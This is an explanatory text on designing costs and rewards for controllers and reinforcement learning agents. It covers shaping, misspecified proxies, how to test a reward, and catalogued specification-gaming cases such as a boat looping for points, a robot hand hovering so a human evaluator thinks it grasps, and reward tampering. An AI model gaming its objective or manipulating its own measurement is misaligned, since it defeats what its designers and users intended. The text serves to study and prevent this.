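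The factor γ in front of Φ(s′) prevents the agent from gaining reward by moving in a loop. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 and back. With the factor, it gains 9 and then loses 10 one step later, which discounts to 9, so the loop adds nothing. Without the factor, it gains 10 and loses the same discounted 9, so it can increase its total reward by repeating the loop.

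If the task can end, Φ must be zero at every state that ends it. The earlier vehicle is 200 steps from its goal, each step costs 1, a crash costs 100, and there is no discounting. With Φ equal to minus the number of steps remaining, driving to the goal earns 200 in shaping. Crashing at once also earns 200, because Φ must be zero after a crash. The totals are 0 for driving and +100 for crashing, so crashing is still better by 100, as it was before the shaping. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the written reward, even when that policy is bad. If the designer leaves Φ at −200 after a crash, crashing earns no shaping and driving becomes the better plan. The designer would welcome that change here, but it alters the objective and should be made in the crash penalty, where others can see it.

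The guarantee also doesn't apply to a planner whose horizon ends before the task does. If the planner looks N steps ahead, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) acts as a terminal reward, so shaping can change its plan, just as a better terminal cost would change the plan of the robot behind the wall.

Gros and Zanon use the same cancellation in MPC. They add λ(x) to the running cost, subtract γλ at the predicted next state, and adjust the terminal cost to match. These changes don't affect the best control, whatever the horizon. With a suitable λ, the new running cost is never negative, which makes stability easier to prove.

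### Many hints or one measure of progress

In driving research, designers often add hints without this guarantee. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compares such a reward with a much simpler one. The more complex reward, taken from an earlier system called Roach, adds up terms for the car's speed, position and direction. Hand-written rules supply the desired value for each.

The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some agents learned to wait through the green light and collect the reward for stopping at the next red one. Many later stopped doing this, but the fully trained agents still approached green lights more slowly than usual.

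The CaRL reward at each step is the percentage of the route completed in that step, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the episode and adds a penalty of 1. The agent can collect at most 100 over a route, so it gains nothing by waiting, and if it crashes it loses the reward for the rest of the route.

The researchers trained agents with both rewards and two batch sizes, which set how much driving goes into each learning update. The benchmark's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction:

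| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

The hints helped with the smaller batch, as designers of shaped rewards would expect, but with the larger one the Roach agents learned not to drive on many routes, because staying still earned high rewards for position and direction. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches smooth learning and make agents more likely to keep such behaviour. Large batches matter because they let many simulators supply data at once. With 30 times as much experience, the CaRL agent scored 64, compared with 73 for a rule-based planner that had extra information about the test scenarios.

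The comparison somewhat favours CaRL, because its reward closely follows the driving score and Roach's does not. It also covers only one learning algorithm, in simulation. The simple reward still needed careful design. The collision penalty had to be small enough that an untrained agent would not reduce its total reward by starting to drive. In a second simulator, where each run continued for 15 seconds even after the car finished its route, the researchers added a constant reward for every step survived, because the agent otherwise had no incentive to avoid crashing after it arrived.

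### Costs written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write rewards. Eureka, a system from Nvidia and several universities, gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and GPT-4 wrote candidate reward functions as short programs. Eureka trained an agent with each, scored the results, and returned a summary to GPT-4 for the next round. In the reported tests, its rewards did better than expert-written ones on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. A successor, DrEureka (2024), used the same approach to train a four-legged robot in simulation to walk on a real yoga ball, and added safety instructions to the prompt for the reward.

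These systems search for a reward in the sense of Singh and colleagues, but a language model proposes the candidates instead of an exhaustive list or a numerical search program. The designer still supplies the score used to choose among them. A score can be easier to write than a reward, because it only has to judge finished behaviour and need not guide an untrained agent or vary smoothly. But if the score for a walking robot is its forward speed in simulation, the search will favour a reward that produces a fast, damaging gait over one that produces a slower, safe one. The score is then the proxy, and the search optimises it by comparing agents trained on many candidate rewards.

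## In what ways can a written cost differ from the intended objective?

People worried about giving a machine the wrong objective well before reinforcement learning existed. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, considered machines that act too fast for anyone to interrupt them. People who use such a machine, he wrote, had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. In control terms, the factory's objective has a running reward for making bottles but no term for whether anyone buys them.

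### Five kinds of mismatch

A missing term is only one way for a cost to go wrong. Suppose a controller heats an office building with ten rooms when it is 10 degrees outside. The designer wants every room near 20 degrees without wasting energy, and each degree of warmth in a room takes one unit of energy per hour. If T is a room's temperature, a sensible running cost for that room is

w(20 − T)² + (T − 10),

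where w is the weight on discomfort. The total is lowest at T = 20 − 1/(2w).

A cost can have the right terms but the wrong weights. At w = 1 the rooms settle at 19.5 degrees, but at w = 0.1 they settle at 15. Double counting has a similar effect. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills, and so penalises collision damage to the car twice.

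A cost can also measure the right concept in the wrong way, as squared thrust often does for fuel. Suppose the designer penalises the difference between the building's average temperature and 20 degrees, and five of the rooms are slightly cheaper to heat. The controller then heats those five to nearly 30 degrees and leaves the others at 10.

A cost can be too narrow in scope, covering only part of the area or period that matters. If only one of ten rooms has a thermometer and the cost counts only that room, the controller heats it and shuts the valves to the other nine. The scheduler that emptied its reservoir by the end of the week had a cost that covered too short a period.

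A written cost can leave out a consequence that matters to the intended objective. Opening the vents lets heat escape, so a controller with no term for air quality keeps them shut. Knox and colleagues describe a car that may accelerate harshly because its reward includes progress but not passenger comfort.

Finally, the controller may be able to influence the measurement. If a warm-air outlet blows across the thermometer, the controller can bring the reading to 20 degrees with a fraction of the energy needed to heat the room. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot hand that a human scored by watching through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it looked as if it was grasping the object. They call it reward tampering when an agent manipulates whatever represents its objective in the world. A navigation system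 would do this if it nudged users towards destinations that were easier to reach.

These kinds overlap, since a missing term is the same as a term with a weight of zero. They are still worth distinguishing because they need different repairs. The designer can correct a wrong weight by changing a number, but changing the weights will not make a thermometer under a warm-air outlet reliable.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

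In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic experiment on such mismatches. They sorted them into misweighting, ontological (a different measure of the same concept) and scope mismatches. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on the proxies, and scored the results with a "true" reward they had also written.

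In the traffic environment, the agent controlled some of the cars on a motorway, and the others followed a model of human driving. In the Covid environment, it chose among five levels of social distancing for a population based on Austin, Texas. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flew a plane over a river. In the glucose environment, it decided every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

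To vary the agents' capability, Pan and colleagues mainly changed the size of their neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. The last two columns of the table show whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether the fall came with an abrupt change in behaviour:

| Environment | Proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weight | No | No |
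| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Covid | Penalises harm to health too little | Weight | No | No |
| Covid | Ignores political cost | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weight | No | No |
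| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontology | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Ontology | Yes | No |

The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and with four of them behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions and warn that a designer who extrapolates from smaller agents may not predict them.

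The clearest case is the proxy that replaced commuting time with average speed. Agents with small networks merged onto the motorway, slowing the other cars slightly, while agents with large networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road. If it merges, all 21 drive at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 30 and the average over all 21 cars rises to 28.6, even though the passengers in the stationary car never arrive.

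In the Covid environment, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but people faced strict rules while few of them were visibly ill. That is the political cost the proxy left out. (It could equally count as a missing term, although Pan and colleagues class it as ontological.)

They also tested other forms of capability. With finer control of acceleration in the traffic environment, agents earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. More Covid testing, which gave the agent better information, slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, under the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward rose and then fell with longer training. The table lists that proxy as harmless because it did no damage as the networks grew, so the count of five depends on which kind of capability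 is varied.

The count also depends on whose objective is treated as the true one. In the glucose environment, Pan and colleagues used that of a patient who wants to minimise the cost of treatment, including the expected cost of emergency visits. Larger networks lowered the health risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. A doctor might well consider the proxy the better objective.

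In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across runs, even where training on the proxy did harm; the exception was the average-speed proxy. A designer who checked only for this correlation would therefore have missed most of the bad proxies. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect problematic agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but each detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

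These results came from simulations with proxies the researchers chose, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real costs fail. Later work on driving found a similar problem. When Jaeger and colleagues used larger training batches, their agents with the many-term reward learned to stand still. Goodhart's law describes the general pattern, in which a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it is optimised.

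### A block, a boat and an aircraft

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses the outcome its designer intended. By 2020 they had collected about 60 examples.

In a Lego task from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), the designers wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a red brick and stack it on a blue one. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the agent earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face when the agent was not touching the brick. The agent flipped the red brick upside down, which is easier than stacking it.

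If both bricks have the same height h and we ignore the studs, a brick's bottom face is at height h whether the brick is stacked on the other one or upside down on the table, so the reward is the same for both outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the reward did not require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, or its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

The second example is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal. Instead of finishing, the agent went in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. (Anthropic cites this case as a forerunner of specification gaming in language models.)

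The written reward has no term for finishing, but adding one might not be enough. Suppose the full course takes 100 seconds and has 30 targets worth one point each, while a small circle earns 3 points every 5 seconds. In 100 seconds, the circle earns 60 points and the race earns 30. A bonus of 50 for finishing raises the race to 80, which beats the circle. But if the game runs for 1,000 seconds, the circle earns 600. A running reward that the agent can collect indefinitely will eventually exceed any fixed terminal reward, so the designer also has to limit the running reward, for example by counting each target only once.

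The third example dates from the late 1990s, when the computer scientist Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to write programs for braking aircraft as they landed. By the usual account, the score favoured programs that stopped the simulated aircraft with little force on it. Some programs applied a force too large for the simulator to store. The value overflowed to nearly zero, so the programs earned near-perfect scores for landings that would have destroyed a real aircraft.

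Overflow works like a car's odometer returning to zero. A 16-bit counter can hold values from 0 to 65,535, so it records 65,536 as 0. The objective of low force was reasonable here, but the number representing force was wrong. Pan and colleagues also found a simulator bug in Riverraid that stopped the plane at the start of a level. Some agents used it to stay alive without shooting.

### Similar behaviour with other causes

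A wrong model or incomplete optimisation, as described earlier, can cause unwanted results without specification gaming. Learned policies can also fail through goal misgeneralisation, in which the objective is correct but the agent learns a different goal that fits its training equally well.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped skilfully over obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, even though the reward was still for reaching the coin. A planner that recalculates its actions from the written cost at every step does not fail in this way, but a learned policy can, because it no longer uses the reward after training.

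A designer can often tell these causes apart with the earlier comparison of written costs:

| Cause of the problem | What the designer finds | What needs changing |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The unwanted behaviour has a lower cost than the wanted behaviour | The cost or its measurements |
| Model error | The plan has a low predicted cost but a high real one | The model |
| Weak optimisation | The behaviour has a higher cost than the wanted behaviour, even in training conditions | The search or the training |
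| Goal misgeneralisation | The behaviour has a low cost in training but a high one in new conditions, though the agent still acts skilfully | The range of training conditions |

The aircraft case falls between two rows. In the simulator, the violent landing had a lower cost than a gentle one, but with correct arithmetic its cost would have been much higher. Krakovna and colleagues count simulator bugs as specification gaming because they treat the training environment as part of the task specification, but the simulator is still what needs to be fixed.

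Knox and colleagues examined eight papers on autonomous driving whose rewards included hints about how to drive. Only three reported the total reward their trained policies earned. Without that figure, readers can't easily tell whether a car crashed often because of its reward or because of poor optimisation.

Knox and colleagues also object to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", which they say "unfairly blame the agent" for correctly optimising a flawed objective. They use "loophole" instead. Krakovna and colleagues also attribute such behaviour to the specification, not the learning algorithm, and call it a good sign when the only aim is to develop better algorithms. The two groups disagree about wording, which can matter in practice because an engineer who thinks of the agent as cheating may try to block each trick when it is usually better to fix the reward.

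### Goals that no sum of step costs can express

In the cases so far, the designer could have written a better cost, but some goals do not fit the usual form. Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends at each step only on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state), not on earlier history.

For example, large electricity customers often pay a demand charge based on their highest power use during the month. *Multiperiod Stochastic Peak Shaving Using Storage* (2020) cites a case in which this charge made up 40 per cent of the bill.

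Suppose a factory can draw 1 or 2 megawatts in each of two hours, and its bill equals its peak draw. Drawing 1 then 2, 2 then 1, or 2 twice gives a bill of 2. If the bill were a sum of hourly charges, the first hour's charge would have to be the same for 1 and 2 megawatts, because "1 then 2" and "2 twice" give the same bill. The second hour's charge would also have to be the same for both, because "2 then 1" and "2 twice" give the same bill. But then drawing 1 twice would also give a bill of 2, when the real bill is 1, so no set of hourly charges can reproduce the real bill.

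The standard reply is to enlarge the state. The designer adds a variable m for the highest use so far:

m(0) = 0, and m(k+1) = max(m(k), u(k)).

A terminal cost of m(N) then gives the exact bill. The variable m resembles the extra variable that turns a running cost into a terminal one, except that it stores a maximum instead of a sum. *Deferrable Load Scheduling under Demand Charge* (2020) uses such a variable, and *Economic MPC with an Online Reference Trajectory for Battery Scheduling* (2024) uses two, because its customer pays separate charges for two sets of hours.

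When the planning window is shorter than the month, the designer still has to decide how heavily to penalise a new peak early in the month. *Baseline-improved Economic Model Predictive Control for Optimal Microgrid Dispatch* (2025) points out that the recorded peak never falls, so a controller with too small an early penalty can lock in a high charge for the rest of the month. Penalising early and late peaks almost equally helps prevent this in practice but weakens the paper's theoretical performance guarantee, so the paper advises balancing the two.

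Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that similar gaps exist in reinforcement learning. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they found a task that no Markov reward can express.

In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, a robot on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always keeps to the same one. The state records only the robot's position. If a reward makes "always north" and "always east" equally good and optimal from the start, both first moves are optimal at the starting square. But if the robot goes north first, the reward must make continuing north better than turning east, and the same must hold for every other direction and square. Abel and colleagues report that no Markov reward can rank the four straight-line policies above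 all the others. If the state also records the direction of the first move, the designer can penalise any departure from it.

The limit does not apply to every definition of a task. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if the designer wants one particular policy that needs no memory, a reward of +1 for the action that policy takes and −1 for any other works. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, accept this but argue that the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly, because learning programs rarely find the best policy in complex environments.

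By that stricter standard, Skalse and Abate found three classes of task that Markov rewards mostly cannot express:

- Tasks with several objectives. One reward can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. This excludes strict priorities, improving whichever objective is doing worst, and maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold.
- Tasks that involve caution about risk. A designer may prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent already has.
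- Tasks about what remains possible. An example is the instruction that a robot must always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does.

An enlarged state helps with the risk example. If the state records the total reward so far and the agent receives the square root of that total at the end, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66, so the agent chooses the safe option.

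Adding a running peak to the state takes only one extra number, but Abel and colleagues point out that a reward based on the whole history becomes very hard to learn, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. Skalse and Abate mention reward machines as an alternative, which are small automata that track the relevant stage of a task, such as whether a robot has already collected a parcel.

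A record of the past is also not enough to determine whether the robot can still return, because that depends on the dynamics ahead. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise all the others, but the list may be wrong in other environments. A planner with a good model could instead require every plan to include a feasible route back, which would make the instruction a constraint.

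*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for it to amount to maximising a sum of rewards, without accepting or rejecting the broader claim that all goals do. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, as a consequence, the designer must be able to compare every pair of outcomes and weigh all values on a common scale. Some designers may refuse to set an exchange rate between delay and injury. If they write a weighted sum anyway, the weights will imply one, as happened with the delivery robot and the cycle lane.

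## How can a designer test a cost before using it?

A designer can check many of the trade-offs in a cost on paper by picking a few outcomes and calculating the total score for each. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks, some of which work this way, and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They examined ten of these closely, asking the authors for details missing from the papers. The checks also apply to cost functions.

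| Check | What the designer asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does any term reward a way of driving instead of a result? |
| 2. Order of preference | When people agree that one trip is better than another, does it also score better? |
| 3. Indifference point | At what risk of failure do acting and doing nothing score the same? |
| 4. Loopholes | Does a trained controller keep doing something unwanted that improves its score? |
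| 5. Missing terms | Do people care about a result that no term measures? |
| 6. Redundant terms | Do two terms measure the same result? |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward until one learning program behaved well? |
| 8. Incomplete description | Do the reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending the task all appear in writing? |

Failing any of the first four checks shows that the reward has a fault. Failing one of the last four is only a warning.

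### Hints about how to drive

Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly rewarded particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or overtaking, and two more were debatable. It is often easy to think of a situation where this encourages the wrong behaviour. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

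The designer has to judge which terms are hints. Staying in the centre of the lane is a hint, so a car should not accept a higher risk of collision to do it. Fuel use is part of the actual goal because people care about it for its own sake, though burning more fuel to avoid a collision is a good trade. Knox and colleagues examined ten publications closely, including eight of the 13. None of those eight separated its hints from the actual goal or discussed a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping.

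### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and the crashing car scored higher under seven of those nine.

One of the seven rewards was published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It reportedly adds 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total damage to the car. On a 1-kilometre route, a parked car scores 0 and a car that crashes halfway scores about 501.

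Another reward had a crash penalty of 50 but also penalised the car at every step for driving below the desired speed. The parked car therefore scored about −3,711, while the crash scored 175. The crash penalty would have to rise to nearly 4,000 for parking to score higher than crashing.

The scores depend on assumptions about speed and route length, but Knox and colleagues expect that other reasonable assumptions would give the same overall result. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where a crash matters much less.

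### How many crashes a reward allows

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still allow far too many crashes. The third check finds the share of successful trips, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same average score:

score(parked) = p × score(arrival) + (1 − p) × score(crash).

Suppose staying parked scores 0, arriving scores +100 and crashing scores −100. Each trip is 10 kilometres long, and crashes happen 5 kilometres in. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when half of all trips end in a crash, which is one crash every 15 kilometres. Under this reward, driving therefore scores better than staying parked for any car that crashes less often than that.

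If the designer wants the limit to be one crash per million kilometres, there must be about 100,000 successful trips for each crash. The rewards for those trips total 10 million, so the crash penalty must also be about 10 million.

Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the two rewards that had passed the second check. One, for crossing a junction, subtracted 0.01 every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and added 1 for getting across. They estimated scores of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until the 20-second time limit. Driving and waiting then have the same average score when the probability of a successful crossing, p, is 0.835. That means a crash in about one of every six crossings, or one every 0.11 kilometres. The distance is a harsh measure for a task that consists only of junctions, but one crash in six crossings is far too many.

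Another version of the same task had blocked views and a 60-second time limit. Waiting would then score −3, and if the other scores stayed the same, crossing could end in a crash about one time in three and still score as well as waiting. A reader needs the time limit to do this calculation, but only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions.

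The other reward was the strictest of the nine, allowing a crash every 1.02 kilometres. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 would crash by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37, an estimate of the added risk from alcohol. Even the strictest reward would favour driving by a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers. The estimate is rough, and many minor collisions are never reported to police, but it could be wrong by a factor of 100 without changing the result.

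### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from learning?

The main objection to such large penalties is that they may prevent learning. Suppose a partly trained car crashes on one trip in a hundred. With a penalty of 10 million per crash, the car loses about 100,000 per trip on average, so its best option is to stay parked, and it never gets the practice to improve.

Knox and colleagues reply that the reward is part of the task and should not depend on how well the car currently drives. To get past the early stage of training, the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or write down the true penalty but begin training with a smaller one and raise it as the car improves. The second method keeps the final objective correct, but Knox and colleagues proposed it without testing it on a driving task and listed a demonstration as future work. A designer could also limit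 the crash rate with a constraint, which needs no penalty weight, but would still have to choose an acceptable rate.

The more recent CaRL reward, published by Jaeger and colleagues in 2025, fails the second check because a car that crashes halfway earns about 50 for progress and loses only 1 for the collision, while a parked car earns nothing. Its designers kept the penalty small for the reason given in the objection, but a designer therefore cannot use the reward to judge whether a trained car is safe enough to drive at all.

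CaRL also bases its reward on the share of the route completed, a measure that Knox and colleagues had questioned. They compared a ride service that always drops its passengers halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the others. Both services average half a route per trip, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 papers that used CARLA. It lists success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score as the most common measures. These show how well the trained car drives but do not test the reward itself. The review also lists sparse rewards and safety guarantees among the field's persistent problems.

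### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had trained a car, looked at what it did, changed the weights or terms and tried again until they were satisfied. The resulting reward may suit only the learning program and conditions used during tuning. Knox and colleagues accept the practice for terms that the designer has declared as hints, and for cases where watching the car changes the designer's understanding of the goal.

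In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error. They surveyed 24 practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They also ran experiments in a version of Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water, where the true score is again the number of steps without hunger. A reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

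The researchers trained agents on 5,196 of these rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score they led to. When they changed only the discount factor or the learning rate (how strongly each experience changes the agent), the new ranking had little relation to the old one, with a rank correlation between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one reward, agents went about 13,000 steps without hunger during training at a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,000 at 0.8. Random differences between training runs also lower such correlations, but this gap persisted over 1,000 further runs.

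In a second study, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. The world had at most 36 squares, and the reward had to work wherever the food and water were. When optimised, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour with food and water in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 53 per cent of the participants failed to specify the task correctly.

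A common cause was that participants rated each situation separately, without considering how rewards add up. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The agent's best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, because it collects 0.3 at every step without risking the −1.

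Booth and colleagues also concluded that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their rewards, meaning that a reward they had tried and rejected did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion was fairly easy to meet, since a difference of 2 per cent of all steps with a single algorithm was enough. The finding about incorrect rewards is stronger because it does not depend on how well an agent learned. The researchers calculated the best policy for each reward directly, and a designer can do the same for a small version of a task before training anything.

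### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A trained agent can also behave as intended under a wrong reward, so watching it may not reveal the error. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give an example with three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent's reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

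Their alternative is to compare the rewards themselves, but subtracting one from the other is not enough. Multiplying a reward by 50 changes every number and leaves the best policy the same, and so does potential-based shaping. Their measure, called EPIC, first converts each reward to a standard form that removes any such shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen sample of transitions, which ignores scale, and converts it to a distance:

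D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. In the example, suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the user, but the agent's reward gives them 2, 0 and 1. If all three count equally, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. EPIC therefore detects the error even while the agent still goes to A.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the regret, which is how much true reward the designer loses by optimising the other reward instead. The limit is proportional to D and holds even in environments with different dynamics, provided the sample covers the transitions that the best policies for both rewards pass through. It also grows with K, a measure of how thinly the sample covers those transitions. For an evenly spread sample with 100 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 40,000, so the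 guarantee may be too loose to be useful.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise EPIC for considering only the best policies and for measuring regret in a way that misses what matters in practice. Their family of measures also standardises the two rewards, divides each by its size and measures the distance between the results. Unlike EPIC, it uses the dynamics of a particular environment, so it can ignore differences that have no effect on average there. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case regret, so optimising the wrong reward can do little harm if the distance is small but real harm if it is large.

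*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains how to read one of these measures. A value near 0 means the two rewards rank policies in almost the same order, and a value near 1 means they rank them in almost the opposite order. Almost all rewards fall near the middle of the scale.

The lower limit applies only to the environment used in the calculation. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower limit that holds in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well, so even a completely wrong reward does no harm.

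Both measures need a second reward to compare with, ideally the intended objective. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and giving more credence to those that agree, although methods trained on the same flawed data could share the same error. The measures are more useful when the designer can write down the intended objective but not easily optimise it. For example, a designer can measure how far a smoothed fuel cost is from the exact one.

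### Tracing a behaviour to a cost term

Once a controller has produced a plan, the designer can start from something it does wrong. To check for loopholes, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the score of the unwanted trip with the score of the same trip changed just enough to remove the bad behaviour. But if the cost has dozens of terms, the designer still has to find out which one causes the bad behaviour.

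A term's size can be a misleading guide to its influence, though many engineers look for the largest term. The earlier cart with s = 10 stops at 99 metres, with an effort cost of 980 and a terminal cost of 10. At that point, moving further would raise the effort cost by 19.8 per metre and lower the terminal cost at the same rate. The two terms have equal influence on where the cart stops, although the effort cost is almost a hundred times the terminal cost.

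*Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (Barron and Zhang, 2025) presents a method based on these rates of change. An expert looks at a plan and states a direction of improvement, such as "faster at step 10". For each cost term, the method calculates how the plan would change if the controller adjusted its controls slightly to reduce that term alone. The term gets a positive score if the plan changes in the expert's direction and a negative score if it changes in the opposite direction.

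In their first simulation, a robot planned 50 steps of 0.1 seconds each along a curved path. It slowed well below its desired speed of 10 metres per second because of a wrongly sensed obstacle, which it would reach almost 40 steps after the point where the expert asked for more speed. At that earlier point, the obstacle term was zero, and the terms for speed and position on the path were the largest. The method still gave the obstacle term the most negative score, and the robot sped up when the researchers removed that term.

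In the second simulation, the robot followed another vehicle and slowed because it had wrongly predicted that the vehicle would brake. The method identified the term for following distance at exactly the planning steps with wrong predictions, although the term's value was below 0.001. In both cases the error was in sensing or prediction, and the cost term was reasonable. A designer who responded by lowering the weight on obstacles would make the robot less careful around real ones.

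The theory behind the method is limited. For linear systems, Barron and Zhang prove that when the weight of a positively scored term increases, some plan in the expert's direction has a lower cost than the old plan. They do not prove that the new best plan lies in that direction, but they report that it does in practice, including for nonlinear systems.

### Conditions nobody thought to compare

Directional corrections begin only after someone has noticed bad behaviour, and the other tests also depend on what the designer thinks to examine. Comparing a crash with staying parked doesn't show how a car will treat cyclists. Measuring the distance between two rewards may miss differences in situations that were not sampled. Most of the rewards that failed with food and water in opposite corners would have passed a test that used only neighbouring corners.

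*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot whose reward depends on the terrain its sensors identify. The robot comes across lava, which its designer never considered. The terrain classifier gives a meaningless output, so the reward for crossing lava is arbitrary and the robot may drive into it. The fault would have been obvious if the designer had thought to compare driving through lava with driving around it.

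A program can do part of this searching. Booth and colleagues cite a method by He and Dragan that shows the designer environments in which the current reward favours the wrong behaviour. A search like this could find the layouts with food and water in opposite corners, but it would find the lava only if someone had put it in the simulator.

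## Why can better optimisation of a proxy make the outcome worse?

Any set of tests will miss some errors in a cost. The harm they do depends on the kind of error and on how thoroughly the controller searches for a low total cost. Many small errors do almost no harm.

### A weight that is slightly wrong

Suppose the designer of the earlier cart really does want the lowest total of effort and squared miss, with s = 1, T = 10 and d = 100. The best plan stops at 90.9 metres and has a true cost of 909.1. If the designer writes a different weight by mistake, the cart stops somewhere else and its true cost is higher:

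| Written weight | Final position (m) | True cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.0 | 2,750 | 202.5% |
| 0.5 | 83.3 | 972.2 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 90.9 | 909.1 | none |
| 1.1 | 91.7 | 909.7 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 95.2 | 929.7 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 99.0 | 981.3 | 7.9% |

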